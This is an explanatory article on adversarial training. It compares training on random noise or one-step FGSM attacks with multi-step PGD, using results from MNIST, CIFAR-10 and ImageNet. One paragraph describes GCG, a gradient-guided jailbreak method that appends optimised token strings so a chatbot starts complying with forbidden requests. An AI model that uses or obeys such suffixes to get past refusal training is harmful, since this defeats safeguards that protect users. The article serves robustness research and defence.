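# Adversarial training against weak adversaries: does training on random noise or easy attacks protect a model from strong ones?

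## Attacks, perturbations and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters the model's inputs to provoke errors, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. Developers use the method on image classifiers and on the language models behind chatbots, which are supposed to refuse certain requests however a user words them. A thorough search for damaging alterations takes a lot of computing, so developers are tempted to use substitutes that take less, such as random noise or a list of known attacks. Since 2014, researchers have tested on several kinds of model whether training on these substitutes also protects against an attacker who searches thoroughly.

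Two research groups independently discovered this weakness in neural networks in 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. They used a model's own gradients to build inputs that it misclassified. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an example with GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, changed the network's answer, although a person could not see the difference.

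### The perturbation set

Researchers fix in advance which changes an attacker may make to an input, because swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog does not reveal an error when the classifier's answer changes. The allowed changes form the perturbation set S. Adding a change δ (delta) from S to the input x gives x + δ. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier as robust at x if it gives the same answer for every δ in S.

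For images, S usually contains all changes up to some size ε (epsilon), which can be measured in different ways. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and an attacker changes them to 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.80. The l-infinity norm of this change is the largest shift of any single pixel, 0.1. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the summed squared shifts, which is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. A second attacker changes only the first pixel, from 0.20 to 0.40. This change has the same l2 norm but twice the l-infinity norm. A limit of 0.1 in l-infinity therefore allows only the first change, while a limit of 0.2 in l2 allows both.

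For a fixed l-infinity limit, the largest possible l2 length grows with the number of values in an image. Changing each of d values by ε gives an l2 length of ε√d, a relation Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) use in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values, so the common l-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) permits an l2 length of up to about 1.7. Noise that moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability also has a length of exactly ε√d. Random noise can therefore be as large as a strong attack and differ from it only in direction.

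Real attackers don't have to stay within these limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but defend the limits, arguing that a model that fails within such a small set will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access further, by whether the attacker sees the model's scores for all possible answers or only the final answer. Even an attacker who sees only the final answer can compute perturbations on a substitute model and try them on the target, since adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

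*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an attack as adaptive if it is built after the defence is completely specified, exploits knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's aims, knowledge and permitted changes). White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. A standard gradient attack at its default settings, for example, uses the model's weights but ignores how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues think such a test has very limited value. They assume that the attacker knows the design, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography.

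### FGSM, PGD and GCG

Training adjusts a neural network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network does worse on input x with correct answer y. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply.

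The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, keeps only the directions:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by the full ε, up where brightening raises the loss and down where brightening lowers it. The idea comes from linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight moves the total by ε·m·n. With 1,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the total moves by 1, though each input moves by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them.

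How well FGSM works depends on the shape of the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that if the gradient is constant throughout the l-infinity ball, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ball. But a single long step can miss far more damaging points nearby if the gradient changes direction inside the ball.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack runs as follows:

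1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and x(t) for the image after t rounds:

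x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) )

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a limit of 0.3. Without the projection, those steps could move a pixel by 0.4, which exceeds the limit. The attacker can also repeat the procedure from new random starting points and keep the best result. Each step takes one gradient computation, while FGSM takes only one in total.

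An attacker can't change text in small steps, because a language model takes tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, and the attacker must either swap a token or leave it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist promising swaps in a string appended to the user's request. GCG then tries a random sample of these swaps on the model and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". Nasr and colleagues report that this usually takes 500 rounds of 512 trials each, for a string of only 20 tokens.

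### A maximum or an average

With these pieces in place, adversarial training fits on one line. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations, averaged over the training data (E stands for the average):

minimise over θ:  E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the most damage an attacker can do to the model's prediction on an image with a permitted change, given the current weights. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights for which even the worst change does little harm. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch, the trainer runs an attack on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. Because each update changes the model, the attack starts afresh on the next batch.

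Noise training looks almost identical on paper. In the form that Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set beside the min-max problem, an average over a fixed noise distribution r takes the place of the maximum:

minimise over θ:  E over (x, y) of [ E over δ from r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Minimizing the maximum loss instead of the average changes which errors training corrects. Suppose that around some image the loss is 0.01 for every perturbation except one in a million, and 10 for that one. The average loss is 0.01001, which leaves noise training practically nothing to correct, but the maximum is 10. Random sampling would need about a million draws to hit the bad perturbation, whereas an attack that follows the gradient may reach it in a few dozen steps. Carlini and colleagues make a similar calculation about testing, where a million random trials have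 slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Robey and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that adversarial examples do sit in regions of very small volume. They say that training on the plain average does not make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations, and they propose a compromise between the two objectives, in which a classifier may fail on a chosen small share of the perturbation set.

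The maximum loss over a set of perturbations is never smaller than the average, so adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise in the same range, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. Training on noise lowers the average loss but puts no useful limit on the maximum.

Finding the allowed perturbation that maximizes a neural network's loss is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Trainers therefore use whatever perturbation their attack finds, and its loss may be lower than the maximum. In practice, adversarial training always trains a model against a particular adversary, which may be a weak one.

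### Weak training adversaries

A weak adversary is a method of choosing perturbations that are usually far less damaging than the worst one in the set. Three kinds recur in the research. Random perturbations, such as pixel noise or random word swaps, don't use the model at all. One-step gradient attacks such as FGSM use the model's gradient, but only once per image. A fixed collection of attacks may include very strong ones, such as prompts that defeated earlier chatbots, but nobody recomputes them as the new model learns to resist them. Nasr and colleagues say this last approach rests on the belief that training on a diverse enough set of attacks will generalise to unseen ones.

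Noise and one-step attacks also mix. A formula from de Jorge and colleagues covers many of the combinations:

δ = ψ( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

Here η is random noise, α is the length of the gradient step, and ψ either clips the result to the permitted range or leaves it unchanged. The perturbation is pure noise when α is zero, and it is FGSM when η is zero, α equals ε, and ψ does not clip.

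Whether an adversary is weak depends on the perturbation set and the model as well as the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is small, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM produces examples close to PGD's, so FGSM is a reasonable adversary to train against. They found that it is a bad one when ε is larger.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the wrong or forbidden output. For images the two are closely related but don't always add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right, and an attack on those 90 makes it misclassify 60. Robust accuracy is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

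Success rates need more care with language models, because a person or a program has to judge whether a reply really complies with a forbidden request. The rate also depends on the number of tries. A prompt that works one time in ten works at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, so counting the best of ten replies gives a much higher rate for the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates are flawed for such reasons. Two rates support a conclusion about which model is safer only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities.

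Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. As *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses, when an attack finds no adversarial example within ε of an image, a better attack might still find one. For example, the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

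Differences of this kind have overturned many published results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, an automatic set of four attacks, on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack itself succeeded on only 52% of attempts against a later defence on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%.

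Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image. If one attack breaks pictures 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks pictures 21 to 50, each alone leaves 70% correctly classified, but an attacker who can use both leaves 50%. They also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, because a network can learn to defeat that specific attack. This can happen through gradient masking, where the network's gradients stop pointing towards damaging perturbations that still exist. Even combined attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and one of the few practical ways to get one is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer.

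## Random pixel noise on MNIST: the 2014 control experiment

In the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples made a network much harder to fool. As a control, they trained other networks on random noise of the same size to test whether the gradient mattered or any perturbation would work.

The networks classified MNIST digits, which are greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. All were maxout networks, in which each hidden unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and passes on the largest. The limit ε was 0.25, which would be a very large change to a colour photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this limit fair for MNIST because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

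For adversarial training, they gave equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. One noise control added either +ε or −ε to each pixel at random. The other drew each pixel's shift uniformly from the range between −ε and ε. Under an FGSM attack the networks did as follows:

| Training | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
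| No defence | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

One kind of noise lowered the error rate by about three points and the other raised it by one. Goodfellow and colleagues give a single figure for each, so differences this small may come from random variation between training runs. The drop from 89.4% to 17.9% with adversarial training is far too large to explain that way.

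Even this one-step attack defeated both noise-trained networks, and a stronger one could only raise their error rates. The 17.9% error rate, however, applies only to FGSM, and multi-step attacks later defeated networks trained this way.

In an appendix to the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues compare noise with gradients a second time. They fed an ordinary maxout network 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, which contain no digit. The network assigned more than half its probability to some digit on 98.35% of them. They also trained a network that made no such errors on Gaussian noise, but changing a noise image by a single gradient-sign step still made that network classify it as a digit.

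### A linear classifier under noise and under attack

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the failure of noise training to the direction of the noise. Noise that averages zero at every pixel does not, on average, change any fixed weighted sum of the pixels. It often has almost no effect on the loss, and in many cases it lowers the loss, making the training image easier.

Suppose it gives each pixel a weight wᵢ and chooses between two classes by whether the weighted total is above or below a threshold. As with FGSM, the worst permitted perturbation follows the sign of every weight, so that all the contributions add up:

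largest change = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is the l1 norm. With random signs, each pixel instead contributes +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ with equal probability. The contributions average zero and partly cancel. Their variances add up to ε² times the sum of the squared weights, so the typical (root-mean-square) change is the square root of that:

typical change = ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

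The attack is therefore stronger than the noise by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If all d weights have the same size, the factor is d/√d = √d. That is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10, and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

Equal weights give the largest gap. If the classifier depends on only one pixel, the two norms are equal and there is no gap. For weights in a random direction, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove that the ratio approaches about 0.8√d as d grows, which is still about 22 for MNIST and 310 for the larger image.

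Suppose an MNIST classifier has 784 weights of 0.01 each, and it classifies an image correctly with a margin of 1, meaning the total would have to move by 1 to reach the threshold. The l1 norm of the weights is 7.84, so with an ε of 0.25 the adversary moves the total by 1.96, which is more than enough to change the answer. The l2 norm is 0.28, so sign noise with the same ε typically moves the total by 0.07.

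Noise could change the answer only if at least 592 of the 784 pixels moved in the harmful direction. The expected number is 392, with a standard deviation of 14. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of reaching 592 is below one in 10⁴⁴. For noise to do as much damage as the adversary, its typical change would have to reach 1.96, which requires an amplitude of 7 on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

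A classifier therefore needs only a small margin to do well on noisy training images. In the example, a margin of four typical shifts, or 0.28, keeps more than 99.99% of noisy copies on the right side of the boundary. An image with that margin is only 4ε = 1 from the boundary in l2 distance, while an adversary with the same limit on each pixel can move it 0.25 × 28 = 7 straight towards the boundary.

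### What each kind of training penalises

The attack and the noise differ even more in their effect on the loss, which is what training responds to. The logistic loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.313 at a margin of 1. The attack lowers the margin to −0.96 and raises the loss to 1.284. Noise lowers the margin to about 0.93 on some draws, with a loss of 0.3326, and raises it to about 1.07 on others, with a loss of 0.2949. These losses average 0.3137, a rise of only about 0.0005. The increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the slight curvature of the loss accounts for the remaining rise.

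Expanding the loss around the original margin gives the general form. Let y be the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, here 0.73:

noise: average rise ≈ ½ · y(1 − y) · ε² · ‖w‖₂²

adversary: rise ≈ (1 − y) · ε · ‖w‖₁

The noise term is proportional to ε² and the adversary's to ε, so halving ε cuts the noise term to a quarter but the adversary's only to a half. Uniform noise has a third of the per-pixel variance of ±ε noise, so its penalty is a third as large. In the example, the first-order formula for the adversary gives a rise of 0.53, well short of the true rise of 0.97, because the loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

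The noise formula is a special case of a result that long predates work on adversarial examples. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) analysed adding noise to training inputs, a common way to improve a network's performance on new, ordinary data. If the noise is small, has zero mean and is independent between inputs, training on noisy inputs amounts to training on clean ones with an added penalty. The penalty is the noise variance multiplied by a sum of squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Bishop's full expansion also contains second derivatives, but these vanish at the minimum, where the outputs match the average of the training labels. For a logistic classifier with the loss used here, Bishop's penalty reduces to the expression above.

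Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples amounts to adding (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁ to the ordinary loss, where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the l1 norm of the loss gradient. They compare this with Bishop's result. Noise training and FGSM training both push a network towards smaller gradients, but their penalties use different norms and differ greatly in strength.

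The choice of norm matters because a classifier with a small l2 norm can still have a large l1 norm. The classifier with 784 weights of 0.01 has an l2 norm of 0.28, as does one with a weight of 0.28 on one pixel and zero on the rest. At the same margin, both therefore incur the same noise penalty, but the adversary can move the first classifier's total by 1.96 and the second's by only 0.07. For a fixed l1 norm, spreading the weight evenly over all the pixels minimizes the noise penalty but leaves the classifier just as vulnerable to the adversary.

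For a single weight of 0.01 at a fixed margin, the derivative of the noise penalty with respect to that weight is about 0.00012. If the weight is on a fully inked pixel, the derivative of the ordinary loss is 0.27, so the noise changes the training signal by about one part in two thousand. The derivative of the l1 term in the adversarial loss is 0.18, about two-thirds that of the ordinary loss.

These formulas are exact only for linear models and small perturbations, and a maxout network with an ε of 0.25 meets neither condition. The paper also tests a linear model, for which FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation. This model, a logistic classifier separating 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with an ε of 0.25. In the maxout networks, Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM training made the weights much more localised, as one would expect from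 pressure to reduce an l1 norm.

As another control, Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the l1 norm of the weights directly. On the first layer of a maxout network, a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but did not improve accuracy on new images. They point out that a fixed weight penalty continues to apply however confident the classifier becomes. In adversarial training, the l1 term is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the margin is wide enough to withstand the attack.

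Image size also affects the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard methods start a network with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so the effect of an attack grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that it grows in proportion to d, but they assumed that the average weight stays the same. Under the 1/√d scaling, ‖w‖₂ stays roughly constant, and so does the effect of noise. Larger images therefore make a network more vulnerable to attack without making noise training any more demanding.

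### Curved decision boundaries

A deep network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is curved. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had proved the square-root ratio for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how far it holds for curved boundaries. If the nearest boundary point lies at l2 distance r from an image, the worst-case perturbation has length r, and random noise needs a length of about √d · r to change the answer, provided the boundary is flat enough.

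The condition on the boundary's curvature is strict. A random direction in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so noise moves the image sideways by about √d · r before moving it a distance r along that path. If the boundary curves towards the image, the noise could reach it much sooner. On a sphere of radius R, the boundary bends by about d · r²/(2R) over that sideways distance, so the bend is negligible only if R is far larger than d · r/2. The theorem therefore requires that a ball with a radius of at least 5d · r fit against the boundary on either side. For MNIST, that radius is at least 3,920 times the distance from the image to the boundary, and it must be larger still for the result to hold with high probability.

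Real networks seem to come close to this. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks and found that the boundaries were nearly flat, except at junctions where regions for more than two classes meet. The theorem allows these junctions because it restricts only the boundary between each pair of classes. Slices are weaker evidence than measuring curvature in all directions, but Fawzi and colleagues considered that too difficult in so many dimensions.

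They also tested the prediction in a setting between noise and attack. They picked a random subspace of m dimensions and searched within it for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer. The predicted length was √(d/m) times r. Across four networks, with 1,000 images for each, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. An adversary confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. In one example, a network misclassified a cauliflower as an artichoke. Pure noise had to be plainly visible to cause this error, but a search over just ten random dimensions found a much fainter perturbation that also caused it.

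Pure noise corresponds to m = 1, where the theoretical bounds are much looser and which those measurements don't cover. Franceschi and colleagues tested this case by gradually enlarging uniform noise until 1.5% of noisy copies changed a classifier's answer. They started with a linear classifier separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then used VGG-19, a deep network for photographs. Their formula, with one constant fitted on the digits, also predicted the VGG-19 results accurately. According to the formula, noise with a limit on each pixel must be about 0.4√d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to have this effect, or roughly 11 times on MNIST and 160 times on a 224 × 224 colour image.

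All these measurements are of networks trained without noise. They show that a network can be very robust to noise yet very fragile under attack, so training on noise would have little to correct. Experiments are needed to tell whether it might still make a deep network more robust to attack.

### Later tests with larger images and stronger attacks

 

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report in an appendix that training on random noise instead of adversarial images did not help. Without a defence, the network classified 40.7% of images correctly under FGSM with a limit of 2 brightness levels out of 255, and 36.7% with a limit of 16. After training on random-sign noise, the figures were 38.8% and 32.7%, and after training on truncated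 Gaussian noise, they were 38.3% and 31.8%.

Both noise-trained networks did slightly worse than the undefended one at every limit tested. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images could shift the figures by only about 0.4 points either way, though retraining might shift them by more. In the same comparison, one-step gradient training, with steps towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, gave 72.9% and 72.2%.

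*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) repeated the uniform-noise control on MNIST with a convolutional network and an ε of 0.3. This network was harder to fool in one step, scoring 76.5% under FGSM without a defence and 77.5% after noise training. Under PGD with 40 steps, the scores fell to 0% and 0.02%. A test with FGSM alone would have made both networks look fairly robust. Chan and colleagues did find some benefit from uniform noise on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

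*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large comparison, covers 229 models trained on seven datasets, including MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on uniform noise had 0.05% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 49.46% for one trained on PGD examples. Noise training took a tenth as long as PGD training per pass through the data. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, to 94.2%, compared with 83.8% after PGD training.

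Zhang and colleagues also tested a method by Robey and colleagues that draws several random perturbations and concentrates on those with the highest losses. This is still far from searching for the worst perturbation. The method reached 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD, apparently an improvement on plain noise, but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss.

Training on noise improved resistance to noise. When Zhang and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.12 per pixel to images that each network had classified correctly, the undefended network stayed correct 47% of the time and the noise-trained network 70%. The PGD-trained network, which was never trained on random noise as such, stayed correct 95% of the time.

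## Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: a modest gain

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report a better result for noise training than the experiments described so far. They trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each training image, they drew σ at random between zero and an upper bound, which they set as high as 0.4 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

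On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared noise-trained networks with an ordinary network and with the PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. On ImageNet, they compared Inception v3 with and without noise training, because nobody had released a robust ImageNet network. They attacked with 100 steps of PGD, each of length ε/25. Noise training made the networks more resistant to small perturbations, but PGD training helped more. They call the gain from noise moderate.

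Earlier experiments showed that training on noise no larger than the attack protects a model much less. Robey and colleagues got similar results with uniform noise at the attacker's limit. Accuracy under PGD was 1.08% on CIFAR-10 and 5.23% on MNIST. Uniform noise within the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018, so Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.4 is 22 times as large.

### From an error rate to a distance

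The size of the noise matters because a formula links a classifier's error rate in noise to the distance from a clean image to the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at l2 distance r from the clean image, a noisy copy is misclassified exactly when the noise component toward the boundary exceeds r. The other components move the image parallel to the boundary and don't affect its classification. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the component toward the boundary is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.

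Let Φ(t) be the normal CDF, the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The error rate μ in noise is then

μ = Φ(−r/σ)

and solving for r gives

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the distance is positive.

Ford and colleagues consider a classifier that gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. If the image had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

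The formula also explains why training on small noise helps so little. It holds approximately for uniform noise too, because a weighted sum over thousands of pixels is close to normal. To classify 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly under uniform noise of 8/255, a network needs a decision boundary only 0.04 from the image. With Gaussian noise at a σ of 0.4, even 80% accuracy requires a distance of 0.34.

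Whether such a distance is enough depends on the size of the attack. An l-infinity attack on a flat boundary facing in a random direction moves the image about 0.8ε√d towards the boundary. On CIFAR-10 that movement is 0.17 for an ε of 1/255 and 1.39 for the usual 8/255, so an image 0.3 from the boundary would cross it only under the larger attack.

De Jorge and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on uniform noise alone and attacked them using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Over three runs, noise training raised robust accuracy for small ε but stopped giving significant protection as ε grew. Noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images less than adversarial perturbations of similar size did. To resist larger attacks, they added a gradient step to each noisy image, a method they call N-FGSM.

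### Errors too rare to sample

By the same formula, a classifier needs an error rate of Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million, to keep errors at least 0.5 away when σ is 0.1.

Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through 50,000 training images, which makes 10 million noisy copies. If every image were already 0.5 from the boundary and σ stayed at 0.1, the network would misclassify about three copies in the whole run. The usual training loss also penalises correct answers with low confidence, so it can widen the margin a little further, but copies close to the boundary become rare as well. A distance of 1.39 would require an error rate below one in 10⁴³, which is too low for random sampling to find such errors in practice.

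A larger σ makes errors common enough to sample, but the network must then classify much noisier images. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at each of several noise levels on CIFAR-10. The table sets their results beside the error rate that a distance of 0.5 would require:

| σ | Error rate needed for a distance of 0.5 | Error on noisy training images | Error on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
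| 0.075 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 37.8% |

At a σ of 0.15, the network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. It misclassified about 4% of test images even with almost no noise, which explains only a small part of the gap. At a σ of 0.25, the training error is below the rate needed for a distance of 0.5, so sampling is no longer the obstacle. The network has learned to handle noise on its training images, but much of that ability does not carry over to new ones.

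A few very fragile images could account for most of the errors in an average error rate. Ford and colleagues checked for this in a network trained and tested with Gaussian noise at a σ of 0.1, and found that about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error to each of these images is within a distance of 0.31.

The gap is wider on ImageNet. A change of length 5.0 is almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph, but to keep errors at least that far away, a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ under noise with a σ of 0.6. The network that Ford and colleagues trained at this noise level misclassified 40.3% of noisy test images.

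### How closely real networks follow the formula

To test whether the formula holds for neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times σ, and most images came close to this. Training on noise and training on PGD examples both increased σ and the distance on average, but noise training increased σ more and PGD training increased the distance more. The PGD-trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its performance on noise.

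PGD can miss the nearest error, so the real distances may be shorter than the measured ones. One ImageNet example shows how large the difference can be. At a σ of 0.08, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of about 0.25. A PGD attack aimed at a particular wrong class found an error at 0.19, but an attack free to choose any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. Even when one kind of error is rare in noise, another kind can therefore lie much closer to the image.

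Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and attacked them along the loss gradient. In the median case, the attack worked on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image where the attack had worked. With random perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 2.6% of these images. At ten times the length, this rose to 41%.

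If the boundary were flat, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's would cause errors on only about 3 images in 100,000. Curvature could explain the difference, but so could a weak attack. Sutton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation along a single direction, and overestimating the distance to the boundary by a factor of 1.6 would be enough to produce the 41%. On ImageNet, where the formula predicts a larger gap between noise and attack, random perturbations ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% of the images that the attack had broken in one network and 1.4% in another.

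Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on large random perturbations. They found that this did not significantly reduce the share of images vulnerable to attack but greatly reduced accuracy, and they argued that the loss outweighs any marginal gain in robustness. They judge noise training more harshly than Ford and colleagues, who used much larger networks and measured resistance to small perturbations of fixed size. Those differences may explain part of the disagreement.

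### The isoperimetric inequality

The distance formula depends on a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues pair it with a theorem that applies to an error set of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and μ the probability that a noisy copy of some image falls in E. For any distance t,

P(a noisy copy lies within t of E) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ )

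The two sides are equal when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Now let m be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, for an error rate below one half. Setting t to m makes the left side one half, and Φ⁻¹(½) is zero, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + m/σ can be at most zero. Therefore

m ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right side is the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, regardless of the boundary's shape.

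The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from the nearest error, but an attacker usually starts from the clean image, which can be much farther from one. For example, a classifier could be right about every point within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every point farther away. At a σ of 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, and only about 1% of noisy copies are more than 5.71 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is then about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one.

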